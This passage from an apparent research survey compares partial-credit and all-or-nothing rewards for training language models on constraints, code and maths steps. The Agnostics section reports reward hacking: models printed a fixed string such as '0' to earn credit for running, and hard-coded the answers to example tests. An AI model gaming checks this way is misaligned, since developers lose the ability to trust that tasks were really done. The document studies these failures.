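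Lowering the mediocre reward helps even though it makes the rewards less varied at the start. In the example, their initial standard deviation is 0.91 when the mediocre reward is 0.8 and 0.44 when it is −1. The variety disappears later, as the policy settles on one output, so a developer who checks only that the first groups have mixed rewards would miss the danger.

### What the theorem proves

The theorem compares training on the true rewards with training on altered rewards that give the mediocre output as low a reward as the worst ones. It shows that the true rewards can delay success by any length of time if the correct output is rare enough at the start. Its main assumptions are a softmax policy, exact gradients followed in tiny steps, a single prompt, and outputs with nothing in common. The mediocre output must also earn more than the policy's average reward at the start, or training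 would make it less likely.

The delay can be arbitrarily long, but the proof guarantees only a slow increase in relative terms. If the correct output starts with probability *p*, then as *p* shrinks, the time to success grows at least as fast as $p^{-14/13}$ with the true rewards and at most as fast as $p^{-1}$ with the altered ones. The guaranteed ratio between the two times therefore grows only as $p^{-1/13}$, so *p* has to fall by a factor of 8,192 for it to double. The actual delay may be much longer, since the proof gives only a minimum.

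It also seems that a policy can get stuck under weaker conditions than the theorem requires. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the theorem requires the correct output to start with a probability below about one in a million and the bad outputs to have a combined probability of 4% to 8%, but the simulated policy stalled with a correct output at 5% and bad outputs at 45%.

### When half-right answers lead to right ones

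The assumption that outputs have nothing in common matters most for language models, because all their outputs come from the same parameters. Shang and colleagues represent each output by a list of features and measure the similarity of two outputs by the inner product of their lists. Raising one output's score also raises the other's if the inner product is positive, and lowers it if the inner product is negative.

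They repeated the simulation with the correct output at 5% and the mediocre one at 50%, changing only the similarity between them. With negative similarity, the policy stalled for longer than with unrelated outputs. They also prove that in some such cases the policy can stay stuck forever, even though some parameters would produce the correct output. With positive similarity, the mediocre output didn't hinder learning. If the two are similar enough, the advice reverses, and lowering the mediocre reward can keep the policy from ever reaching the correct output, because pushing the policy away from one output also pushes it away from the other.

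In the ibuprofen example, a 160-word reply that meets every requirement except the 150-word limit is nearly correct. Rewarding it probably helps, since the model only has to learn to cut ten words. A reply that stays short by never mentioning the blood thinner takes a different approach, and getting better at such replies may not bring the model any closer to including the warning.

The trap also can't arise if a model learns each part separately, because it requires whole outputs to compete with each other. With two independent parts and a fractional reward, training raises the chance of getting each part right at a speed that depends only on that part. The hard part may improve slowly, but mastering the easy part doesn't slow it further.

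This helps explain why practical advice conflicts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of lessons from training runs, recommends partial credit to fix the problems of all-or-nothing rewards. In its hardest mathematics run, all-or-nothing rewards left 70% of steps with no gradient. It compares a continuous reward to a ramp, on which "there is always a direction to climb", but this is true only if half-right answers lead towards right ones.

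*AdaC-GRPO* (2026) reports that in visual Sudoku, credit for each correctly filled cell reinforced answers that satisfied local rules but were invalid as a whole, so the final method used an all-or-nothing reward for the grid. *ANCORA* (2026), which trains models to write formally verified outputs, also dropped partial credit for outputs that were valid in form but wrong in content, because it destabilized training. However, *ANCORA* attributes the instability to noise in the reward, which is a different problem from a policy settling on a mediocre answer.

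### Training on pairs of constraints

Shang and colleagues looked for the trap in language models by adding the same two constraints to each of 4,000 ordinary prompts. The constraints came from IFBench, a set of instructions that a program can check. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,000 steps, sampling 96 rollouts per prompt. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

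In one dataset, the reply had to start with a verb, and each word had to start with the next letter of the alphabet. The verb constraint was much easier for the model at first. With partial credit, the model reliably learned that constraint but not the other. With the all-or-nothing reward, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. This outcome varied even with a fixed random seed, because GPU calculations aren't perfectly repeatable and success depended on sampling enough replies that met both constraints.

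In another dataset, the reply had to include exactly 13 numbers and put every word on a new line. The model met these two constraints about equally often at first, and both rewards worked well. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct showed the same contrast between constraint pairs with unequal and similar initial success rates.

But unequal difficulty doesn't always cause a trap. An appendix describes two more pairs of constraints for Qwen3-1.7B in which one constraint was much easier at the start, yet the model quickly learned both with partial credit. One pair required every standard punctuation mark and at least seven names from a list. The other required the response to start with a verb and to count from 10 to 50, printing only multiples of seven. The all-or-nothing reward also worked for one of these pairs but failed for the other, as it often does when fully correct outputs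 are very rare at the start of training.

The verb constraint appears both in a pair that left the model stuck and in one that didn't, so an easy constraint isn't enough to cause the problem. The difference may be how similar half-correct replies are to fully correct ones. A model can add six numbers to almost any reply that starts with a verb, but to follow the alphabet rule it has to choose every word differently.

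These experiments show that the trap can happen in a real language model, but not how often it does. Shang and colleagues tried several pairs of constraints for each model and reported ones they considered representative. Every prompt in a dataset had the same two constraints, whereas ordinary training mixes thousands of combinations. With that variety, a constraint that is hard to learn from one prompt may be easier to learn from another.

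### A safe answer that pays too well

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same trap while trying to get models to fall back on a safe action, such as admitting that they can't solve a problem, when an attempt would probably fail. Success earned 1, an error 0, and the fallback a value *c* in between.

The first test of this used a small neural network that had to either find its way through a maze or retreat to a safe square that was easy to reach. With *c* at 0.4, both GRPO and RLOO (a similar method that compares each rollout with the average of the others) soon produced a network that always retreated. In further RLOO runs with *c* at 0.1, the network stopped retreating. At 0.2, it still solved some mazes but stopped improving, and at every tested value from 0.3 up, it always retreated. Bonuses for varied behavior didn't help.

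RLOO did learn a useful policy when *c* was below the network's success rate. This agrees with the condition in Shang and colleagues' theorem. If $p_S$ is the chance of success and $p_F$ the chance of falling back, the average reward is $p_S + c\,p_F$. The fallback earns more than that whenever

$$c > \frac{p_S}{1 - p_F}$$

The right-hand side is the success rate among real attempts. If a network solves 20% of the mazes it attempts, a safe square with a reward of 0.4 is the better choice at that moment. But if the network retreats there, it stops practicing and never becomes skilled enough for attempts to yield a higher average reward. A fallback is an extreme case because it contains no part of a solution, while a half-correct answer often does.

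Changing the training objective can reduce the problem without changing the order of the rewards. Arora and colleagues maximize a weighted sum of the logarithms of the chance of success and the chance of avoiding an error. The logarithm falls steeply as success becomes rare, which keeps the gradient from vanishing. On AIME mathematics problems, their most cautious model cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, and its success rate was 3.1 percentage points below that of a model trained only for success. The method still has to sample some successes, because if every rollout in a group falls back, they all get the same weight and the update is zero. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* instead changes the update to account for how improbable each good output was. In the maze, Arora and colleagues' method did better than an update of this kind.

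### The AdvancedIF comparison

Ordinary training sets are more varied than these experiments, and He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, compared rewards on one. They trained Llama 4 Maverick on human-written prompts, with a rubric for each prompt and a specially trained language model as the verifier. The rewards were all-or-nothing, fractional, and a hybrid that added half of one to half of the other. The benchmark has three categories: complex instructions in a single message, instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, and instructions in a system prompt (the developer's standing directions to the model). These are the percentages of replies that met every criterion:

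| Reward | Complex | Carried over | System prompt | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Hybrid | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Fractional | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

He and colleagues conclude that a stricter reward gives the model a better incentive to satisfy the whole rubric. The reported averages support this, but the individual scores are puzzling. The hybrid's three scores average 52.8, not the reported 55.7, which would put it below the fractional reward. On complex instructions, the fractional reward does almost 11 points worse than no training, yet on carried-over instructions it beats the all-or-nothing reward by 8 points. Every other model in the paper scores higher on complex instructions than on carried-over ones, so the fractional reward's scores for the two may have been swapped.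 That is only a guess, but without a correction the table can't show which kinds of instruction benefit from stricter grading.

The benchmark also counts only full passes, which is what the all-or-nothing reward trains for. This is a fair test for someone who needs every instruction followed, but it can't show whether the fractional reward led to fewer failed instructions per reply. The comparison covers one base model and one training verifier, and it gives a single score per reward with no error range.

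He and colleagues also suspect that verifier mistakes added noise to the fractional reward. Such mistakes were probably common, since the verifier's F1 score for agreement with human graders was 0.728, where 1 is perfect. But it isn't obvious that they would hurt the fractional reward more than the all-or-nothing reward. If a verifier wrongly fails each of seven criteria 10% of the time, a perfect reply passes the all-or-nothing test only 48% of the time, while its fractional reward averages 0.9. The two rewards also treated false self-praise differently. Failing either of two extra criteria meant to prevent such problems could make a reply fail the all-or-nothing test, but it would lower a fractional reward only slightly.

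Getting stuck on half-correct answers probably doesn't explain the result. That happens when full passes are rare, but the model fully passed 51% of the benchmark before training. If the training prompts were about as hard, the model had plenty of full passes to learn from under all-or-nothing grading. The experiment is stronger evidence that strict grading suits a model that is already fairly good than that partial credit leaves models stuck.

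### Later comparisons disagree

Two later groups compared the same two rules on the same 16,000 training prompts with three small models, and came to nearly opposite results. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the fractional reward produced more full passes in 17 of 21 comparisons, with an average lead of about 0.7 points. In *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026), the all-or-nothing reward won nine of 12, including two of three on AdvancedIF. This table shows the all-or-nothing reward's lead, in percentage points, for the models and benchmarks that both groups used:

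| Model | Benchmark | Zhang and colleagues | *Rubrics to Tokens* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | IFEval | −1.5 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | IFBench | −1.3 | +0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MulDimIF | −1.3 | +9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | −1.1 | +1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IFBench | −0.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MulDimIF | −1.3 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | IFEval | −0.8 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | IFBench | −2.8 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | MulDimIF | −0.7 | −0.1 |

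The groups used different training software and different versions of the DeepSeek-V3 judge. Either difference might matter, and so might chance. Both groups were also promoting their own methods and used the two simple rules as baselines, so neither had much reason to tune those rules.

The largest gaps come from one unstable run. When *Rubrics to Tokens* trained Llama-3.2-3B on the fractional reward, the share of successful rollouts dropped sharply while the outputs became more random. A model stuck on half-correct answers should instead produce less random outputs as it settles on one kind of answer, and its score should level off. *Rubrics to Tokens* attributes the instability to ambiguous credit, and training remained stable when the method also directed credit to the tokens relevant to each constraint.

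Across both studies, fractional training raised the full-pass rate above the untrained model's in 32 of 33 comparisons. So on varied instructions, partial credit didn't generally stop models from learning to satisfy all the constraints. Some models may still have stalled on particular prompts, which a benchmark average would hide.

Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeIF*, went further and gave partial credit *within* a constraint, according to how badly the reply missed it. They wanted to keep many near misses from adding up to more than real successes. Suppose one reply meets two of four constraints and misses the others completely, while another narrowly misses all four and scores 0.8 on each. A plain average would give them 0.5 and 0.8. In *ScopeIF*, all the near misses together are worth less than one satisfied constraint, so the rewards are 0.5 and 0.2. A reply that meets more constraints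 therefore always gets a higher reward. The method outperformed existing reward schemes, especially on constraints that apply to particular parts of a reply. But its reward ordering doesn't rule out getting stuck on half-correct answers, because Shang and colleagues' policy stalled even though the correct answer had the highest reward.

Zhang and colleagues' own method avoids middling rewards. It takes a failed reply, deletes the unmet constraints from the prompt, and trains on the shortened prompt and the reply as a full success. The same reply still earns zero for the original prompt. The method produced more full passes than either simple rule in all 21 comparisons.

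### Checking for the trap before training

A developer can look for most of the warning signs by sampling many outputs per prompt from the untrained model and grading each part. The samples have to be large because full passes can be rare. If 0.4% of outputs pass fully, 2,000 outputs will contain only about eight passes. The developer should also do the calculation separately for each prompt or group of very similar prompts.

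Suppose a task has an easy part that passes 80% of the time and a hard part that passes 2% of the time, and both pass together 0.4% of the time. Several measurements then point to a trap:

- **Half-correct outputs are far more common than correct ones.** Here about 81% of outputs get exactly one part right, roughly 200 for every full pass.
- **Half-correct outputs earn more than the current average.** The average fractional reward is 0.41, so an output that earns 0.5 has a positive advantage.
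- **Success on the easy part goes with failure on the hard one.** Independent parts would pass together 1.6% of the time, four times the observed rate. The hard part passes in only 0.5% of outputs that get the easy part right, but in 8% of the others.

Similarity is harder to measure. Based on the theory, the developer can test for it by training a copy of the model for a few steps on half-correct outputs and checking whether some known correct outputs become more or less likely. If they become more likely, partial credit is probably safe despite the other signs. This test might have distinguished the alphabet rule from the multiples of seven, which difficulty alone did not.

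The developer can use the same samples to check whether all-or-nothing grading is a realistic alternative. At a full-pass rate of 0.4%, about 6% of groups of 16 rollouts contain at least one full pass, compared with 32% of groups of 96. If a very large sample contains no full passes, the developer needs easier prompts or, despite the risk of a stall, a partial-credit warm-up before all-or-nothing training.

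## Does rewarding the share of tests passed produce better code?

Code is a good place to test partial credit because developers already grade programs in parts, using unit tests. Each unit test runs the program on one input and compares the output with the expected one. Competition problems often come with dozens of tests. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted a median of 101 tests per problem in one common training set and 10 in another. The fractional reward for a program is the share of tests it passes, or its pass rate.

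Whichever reward they train with, researchers usually judge the finished model by full passes. The standard measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled programs passes every test. To estimate it for a problem, they sample *n* programs, count the number *c* that pass everything, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If 4 of 16 programs pass, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is about 73%. pass@16 is 1 if any of the 16 programs passes and 0 if none does. A model's average pass@1 therefore measures how reliable it is, and its average pass@16 measures how many problems it can solve at least occasionally.

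Graded rewards for code are older than GRPO. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes systems from 2023 and 2024 that gave different rewards for syntax, type and runtime errors, and one that counted the tests passed. By 2025 the all-or-nothing reward was common. *MiMo* (2025), Xiaomi's report on a 7-billion-parameter model, describes it as existing practice and gives DeepSeek-R1 as the example. Graded rewards are still in use. *MAS-OPD* (2026), which trains teams of models, uses the share of tests passed as the reward. *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (2026) gives 1 for a full pass, 0.6 times the share of tests passed for most other programs, and −0.5 for a program that doesn't compile.

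### A comparison that changed only the reward

Li and colleagues compared the two rewards while holding the rest of the training fixed. They trained three models on 3,521 Python problems from LeetCode and LiveCodeBench, and tested them on 403 problems held out from the same two sources. Each of the 768 training steps used 64 problems with 16 programs for each, so a run went through the training set about 14 times. There was no KL penalty, and every update used fresh programs from the current model. All three models trained with GRPO, and one also trained with RLOO. These are the average scores on the test problems, in percent:

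| Model and method | pass@1, all-or-nothing | pass@1, pass rate | pass@16, all-or-nothing | pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

At pass@1, models trained with the two rewards scored within 0.3 points of each other in three of the four comparisons, and all-or-nothing scored 2.2 points higher in the other. At pass@16, all-or-nothing scored higher in all four, by about 2 points.

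The evidence for that lead is weaker than it appears. In the comparison that used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and GRPO, 15 test problems were solvable only after all-or-nothing training and 8 only after pass-rate training. Twenty-three tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The four comparisons also use the same test problems, so their results aren't independent. The study is good evidence that rewarding the pass rate brought no large benefit here, but weaker evidence that it did any harm.

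With GRPO, the model trained on the pass-rate reward improved clearly faster at first, but the all-or-nothing model then caught up. With RLOO, the early lead was much smaller. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which RLOO leaves out, magnifies the differences between partly correct programs while few programs pass every test.

The model also learned to solve nearly the same problems under both rewards. In the GRPO runs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the outcomes matched on 97% of training tasks, with 2,650 solved under both rewards and 774 under neither. The 97 tasks solved under only one reward split 52 to 45. On the test set, the outcomes matched on 94% of tasks. Partial credit should have made the largest difference on problems the model otherwise never solves, but it led to solutions for at most a few dozen of them and left the other 774 unsolved.

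Li and colleagues also tried two more elaborate rewards on the same model. One gave harder tests more weight, with difficulty estimated from the pass rates of that model and two others. It reached 40.4% at pass@1 and 55.3% at pass@16. The other used the pass rate for the first 256 steps and all-or-nothing grading for the remaining 512. It reached 40.6% and 57.8%, almost the same scores as all-or-nothing training from the start.

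### Why the extra feedback didn't help

The pass rate adds little to an all-or-nothing reward if a problem's tests tend to pass and fail together, because most programs then score close to 0 or 1. Li and colleagues found many scores in between. Among groups whose programs didn't all get the same score, 77.5% contained at least three different scores, and 47.2% of the programs scored strictly between 0 and 1.

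They then tested whether this feedback moved the model towards correct programs. The test used an early checkpoint from a pass-rate run and worked as follows:

1. They picked problems for which none of the 16 sampled programs passed every test. In such groups the all-or-nothing reward produces no update at all, so the pass rate has its best chance to help.
2. For each problem, a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote a reference program that passed every test. This worked for 392 problems.
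3. They made one small GRPO update on the 16 failed programs, with their pass rates as rewards.
4. They measured how much the update changed the log-probability of the reference program.

The changes clustered tightly around zero. For comparison, the researchers added a reworded copy of the reference program to each group and gave the copy a reward of 1. The same kind of update then made the reference program noticeably more likely under either reward scheme.

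That comparison favors the groups with a correct program, because training on a reworded copy of the reference makes the reference more likely. The probe also tracks only one correct program per problem, written by a different model, so it could miss an update that moved the model towards another valid solution. And a single step can't show the cumulative effect of hundreds. But the result fits the training runs, in which many more groups produced an update and the final scores barely changed.

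Li and colleagues repeated the probe on 20 of the problems, using one program at a time, to see why the updates had so little effect. In many groups, some programs pushed the model towards the reference and others pushed it away, so their effects largely canceled.

One of their examples shows how this happens. The task gives a grid of integers and asks, for each cell, for the product of all the other cells, modulo 12,345. One sampled program multiplied the whole grid together and divided by each cell in turn. Division doesn't generally work on remainders, so the program had to keep the full product, which is enormous for a large grid. It passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another program took a more promising approach but had a logical error that needed only a small repair, and it passed fewer tests. The pass-rate reward made the brute-force program more likely and the promising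 one less likely.

To find out how common such cases were, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare every failed program with the reference and name the main cause of failure. They counted a program as helpful if a small patch could fix it, and as harmful if it used the wrong algorithm, relied on guessed patterns in the tests or ran too slowly. Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both kinds. In 116 of those 318 (36.5%), the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one. In 225 of the 392 groups (57.4%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while a helpful one had a negative advantage.

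The 36.5% held up fairly well when they changed the judge and its instructions, ranging from 28.8% to 37.4%. The 57.4% was less stable, falling to 41.9% when they withheld each program's pass rate from the judge and to between 21.5% and 26.6% with GPT-5.4 as the judge. A group counts toward the 57.4% if it has just one bad pair among its 16 programs, so even that higher figure is weak evidence of how strongly the updates conflict. In the other 202 mixed groups, the best fixable program scored at least as well as the best harmful one. The pass rate is therefore a noisy guide to progress, but by this measure it is right more often than wrong.

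The brute-force program's answers are correct, and someone with small grids could use it as it is, so 84% is a reasonable reward for that use. The reward is misleading only if the goal is a program that passes every test. In that case, the brute-force program can displace better ones, as the theory of middling outputs explains.

### Easy tests outnumber hard ones

The pass rate counts every test equally, but tests differ greatly in difficulty. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B attempt programming problems from the TACO dataset, and classed a test as easy if more than 80% of the model's programs passed it. For 53% of the problems, over 90% of the tests were easy.

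Suppose a problem has 18 simple tests and two hard ones. Program A passes only the simple tests. Program B uses a method that works for the hard cases but fails four of the simple tests. The pass rates are 0.90 and 0.80, so A gets the larger reward, although B may be closer to a full solution.

Wang and colleagues explain the problem in terms of the group's average reward. In a weighted sum, test *j* contributes $w_j\rho_j$ to that average, where $\rho_j$ is the share of programs that pass it. When easy tests are numerous, they dominate the total, so a program gets above the average mainly by passing more easy tests than the others. But a test that every program passes adds the same amount to every reward and to the average, so it doesn't affect which programs score above average. The bias comes from easy tests that some programs fail.

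*MiMo* deals with unequal tests by sorting them into difficulty levels, according to how often programs from several models pass them, and giving each level its own share of the reward. The idea comes from programming-contest subtasks. Under the soft version, the tests within a level split its points equally. Under the strict version, a program earns a level's points only if it passes all the tests in that level and in every easier one. If the simple and hard levels are worth half each, the example works out like this:

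| Reward | Program A: 18 simple tests | Program B: 14 simple and 2 hard tests |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Pass rate | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| *MiMo*, soft | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| *MiMo*, strict | 0.50 | 0 |

The soft version reverses the ranking of the two programs, and the strict version scores B as a complete failure. "Weighting by difficulty" can therefore produce nearly opposite results for the same program.

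It isn't clear how much this weighting contributed to Xiaomi's model. The model's LiveCodeBench score rose from 52.3% to 57.8% during reinforcement learning, but that training also covered mathematics and included several other changes. *MiMo* only briefly compares its two versions of the reward with a baseline. It also leaves out details needed to reproduce the reward, so Li and colleagues call their own difficulty-weighted reward a best-effort approximation. Their null result is therefore stronger evidence against difficulty weighting in general than against Xiaomi's version of it.

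Wang and colleagues went further and also corrected for the number of tests at each difficulty. Their weight for test *j* is

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha\rho_j}}{N(\rho_j) + \delta}$$

The numerator is larger for tests that few programs pass, and a larger $\alpha$ widens the difference. $N(\rho_j)$ is roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate, and $\delta$ is a small constant that keeps the division stable. In the example, the 18 simple tests together would count for less than the two hard ones. The weights also change during training, because pass rates rise as the model improves.

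They trained Qwen3-8B with each reward and let it revise each program up to three times after seeing test results. These are the pass@1 scores, in percent, without any extra reward for passing everything in the three graded versions:

| Reward | HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench-Hard | LiveCodeBench | CodeElo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 91.2 | 60.9 | 43.3 | 30.5 | 31.6 |
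| Pass rate | 91.7 | 59.5 | 43.5 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| Weighted by difficulty | 91.5 | 59.8 | 41.6 | 30.3 | 35.2 |
| Weighted by difficulty and number | 92.3 | 62.1 | 45.2 | 31.1 | 37.6 |

The plain pass rate again did not beat all-or-nothing grading, and difficulty weights alone gave mixed results, much as Li and colleagues found. Only the fully corrected weights did better on every benchmark. Adding a reward for passing every test raised the CodeElo score further, to 40.4%.

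Only part of that improvement comes from partial credit. The graded rewards scored each attempt separately, while the all-or-nothing reward scored the whole sequence of attempts. The full method also favored solutions that needed fewer attempts. When Wang and colleagues removed the partial credit but kept their other changes, the model scored 34.7% on CodeElo, so about 3 of the 8.8 points gained over ordinary all-or-nothing training came from those other changes. The remaining 6 or so points are the best evidence here that credit for individual tests can improve the final model, provided the weights are corrected.

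### Credit for programs that only run

A cruder kind of partial credit rewards a program just for running. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained models to write in less common programming languages. Many programs crashed before producing an answer, so a small reward for running seemed a sensible first step. The team trained Qwen3-4B on 5,369 competition problems in Lua, a scripting language. A program earned 1 if it passed every test and 0.2 if it ran without errors but gave a wrong answer.

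The 0.2 reward became common much faster than the full reward during training. The model often announced a "draft" answer and then wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". In a separate attempt, Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues rewarded programs that passed only the example tests shown in the prompt, and models learned to write the expected answers to those examples directly into the code. The researchers kept the all-or-nothing reward.

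GRPO scores each program relative to the others in its group, so a reward of 0.2 for running without passing can produce as large an advantage as a reward of 1. If none of 32 programs passes and eight of them run, the eight get an advantage of +1.73, the same as if they had solved the problem and the rest had failed. Cutting the reward to 0.02 would not change that advantage. Even when some programs in the group pass fully, a program that earns 0.2 for merely running stays above the average as long as crashed programs outnumber full passes by more than four to one. That will be true of many problems in a language the model handles poorly.

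The evidence that partial credit lowered scores is weaker than the evidence that it changed the models' behavior. On the Lua version of LiveCodeBench, two models trained with the 0.2 reward scored 18.6% and 20.2%, compared with 23.0% for the main all-or-nothing model. But two repeat runs with the same all-or-nothing settings scored 19.9% and 21.6%, so the ranges overlap. The gap was wider on 105 held-out competition problems, where the partial-credit models scored 13.3% and 15.6% and the main all-or-nothing model scored 24.8%. Both partial-credit models still beat the untrained model's 11% on LiveCodeBench, so they learned some Lua as well as the trick.

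Ouyang and colleagues tried a reward that only required valid syntax, which is easier to achieve than passing tests. Two models that write from left to right changed little, but DiffuCoder, which writes by repeatedly filling in masked text, fell from 65.2% to 49.4% on HumanEval and got worse on all four other benchmarks. The experiment is a warning about giving credit for something a program can achieve without attempting the task. Credit for the share of tests passed is harder to get that way, though a program that always returns the same answer can still pass some tests on problems with few possible outputs, such as yes-or-no questions.

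### When the pass rate helps

Two model developers report opposite results. In *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), the model trained with the pass-rate reward scored 61.0% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 59.2% for the all-or-nothing reward. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning models, lists the pass-rate reward among approaches that didn't work. Training was faster because it discarded only a third as much data for lack of varied rewards, but the final LiveCodeBench score was 2% lower and the length of the model's answers grew more slowly.

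The length of the runs may explain part of this disagreement. The comparison in *Klear-Reasoner* stopped after 100 steps, when the early speed-up could still have been visible, and the one in *Magistral* went on for 250. This table gives the lead of the pass-rate reward over the all-or-nothing reward on various versions of LiveCodeBench, in percentage points at pass@1:

| Source | Model | Lead of the pass rate |
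|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | +0.3 |
| Li and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | +1.0 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | −1.2 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −1.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | −0.9 |
| *Magistral* | Mistral model | about −2 |
| *Klear-Reasoner* | 8B model | +1.8 |

Every difference in the table is smaller than the 3-point spread between the identical Lua runs, so on ordinary competition problems the choice between the two plain rewards seems to matter no more than random variation between runs.

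The strongest result in favor of the pass rate comes from problems that the model couldn't solve at all. On the invented puzzle language of Sun and colleagues, all-or-nothing training failed on its own but succeeded after a warm-up on the pass rate. Li and colleagues used the same two-stage approach and saw no gain. The difference probably lies in the problems. The untrained model couldn't solve any of the puzzles, so an all-or-nothing reward gave no signal anywhere in the training set. In a mixture of LeetCode and LiveCodeBench problems, the model can already solve many, and what it learns from those may help with harder ones, so a warm-up adds little.

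The 742 training puzzles also all called for the same kind of strategy, so a lucky success on one taught the model something about the others. Solving a hard competition problem, by contrast, may teach a trick that few other problems need. Sun and colleagues argue that a large mixed training set gives the model less practice on each hard problem, and that average scores then hide any progress on those problems. This could be why both models compared by Li and colleagues failed on the same 774 training problems, though the two rewards were about equally unsuccessful on them.

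There is less evidence for cases between these extremes. Sun and colleagues report that a 100-step warm-up also made training faster and steadier when the model could occasionally solve the problems from the start. But the warm-up wasn't always necessary. When they trained the same model to write simulations of bouncing balls, some of which it could already get right, they used the all-or-nothing reward throughout, and the share of training problems solved jumped to about 70% near step 200.

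Neither study found a lasting benefit from using the pass rate throughout training. On the puzzles, partial credit seems to work best for getting a signal from problems that would otherwise give none, and it can then be withdrawn.

Partial credit may also work better when each rewarded part is a real step in the solution. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gave a model rising rewards for each correct step of a reasoning problem, and the share of completely correct answers climbed to over 90%. A correct step usually has to appear in the final solution, whereas a program can pass an easy test using a method that can't lead to a full solution. But another version of the model in that experiment raised its average reward to about 0.6 without ever producing a completely correct answer.

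Faulty tests are another reason to use the pass rate. If one of 16 tests expects the wrong output, all-or-nothing grading gives every program zero, including a correct one, so the model learns nothing from that problem. Under the pass rate, the correct program earns 15/16 and still scores higher than most wrong ones. *Klear-Reasoner* found such tests in public datasets, and training went better after its developers filtered out problems that a strong model rarely solved. Filtering reduces the advantage of partial credit, but it also discards problems that are merely hard.

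### What small models and critic-free training leave open

Most of these comparisons used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. A stronger model might make different mistakes. If most of its failed programs use the right method and contain one small bug, the pass rate will rank them more sensibly than it ranked the brute-force solution to the grid problem. But a stronger model also fully solves more problems, which leaves fewer groups where partial credit can help. Which effect is larger probably depends on how hard the training problems are, and none of these studies varied model size and difficulty together.

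GRPO and RLOO are also both critic-free, meaning they have no value model like PPO's. A value model predicts the reward at each point in the text, so its prediction could in principle drop when a program commits to a slow method, and training could then penalize that choice specifically. That might reduce the cancellation that Li and colleagues observed. It wouldn't fix the ranking, because a value model trained on pass rates would learn to predict 0.84 for the brute-force program, which is still a high reward.

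Li and colleagues also kept the same learning rate and other settings for every reward. This makes the comparison clean, but the pass rate might do better with different ones. All their problems are short Python exercises with a single correct behavior. Software agents working in whole repositories face longer tasks with different kinds of tests, and *CodeLift* (2026) uses both a pass-rate reward and *MiMo*-style weights as baselines for such agents. Near misses are common in this kind of work. In *Zero2Repo* (2026), which asks agents to build software from scratch, 95 of the 121 submissions that fell short passed at least 90% of the hidden tests, and on one task a submission could pass 387 of 388 tests and still fail. Such a submission would get no credit from an all-or-nothing reward and most of the credit from a pass rate, although GRPO could then magnify a gap of one or two tests between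 near misses.

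## Does grading the steps of a solution work better than grading the result?

A written solution to a mathematics problem also has parts, but each step depends on earlier ones. An algebra mistake in the third line usually makes everything after it wrong, whereas a program that fails its third test can still pass its tenth. A grader can check only the final answer, which gives an outcome reward, or score each step as well, which gives a process reward. Process rewards give partial credit to solutions that go wrong halfway. They also make credit assignment easier, because each score applies to a particular step.

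### Where step scores come from

The most direct way to get step scores is to pay people to mark each step of a solution right or wrong. Another is to have the model finish the solution many times from the end of each step, and score the step by the share of continuations that reach the known answer. This needs no annotators, but it takes a lot of computation, and it measures how likely the model is to reach the answer from that step, not whether the step is correct. A wrong step can score well if the model tends to correct the mistake later. If no continuation succeeds, every step scores zero, as happened to Prakash and Buvanesh on their graph problem. A third way is to have a language model judge each step.

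People can't label every rollout during training, so developers often train a process reward model, or PRM, to imitate their labels. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced the last layer of the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one that outputs a single number. They trained it to tell correct steps from incorrect ones using PRM800K, a public set of human labels. In one example, its scores range from 0.99 for a sound step to −0.70 for a wrong one. The PRM's average F1 score was 57.5 out of 100 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution. That beat the previous best, so even a good PRM of the time made many errors.

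To use the scores in training, the program attaches each one to the last token of its step. The usual method then values step *t* by adding up its own score and all the later ones:

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_n$$

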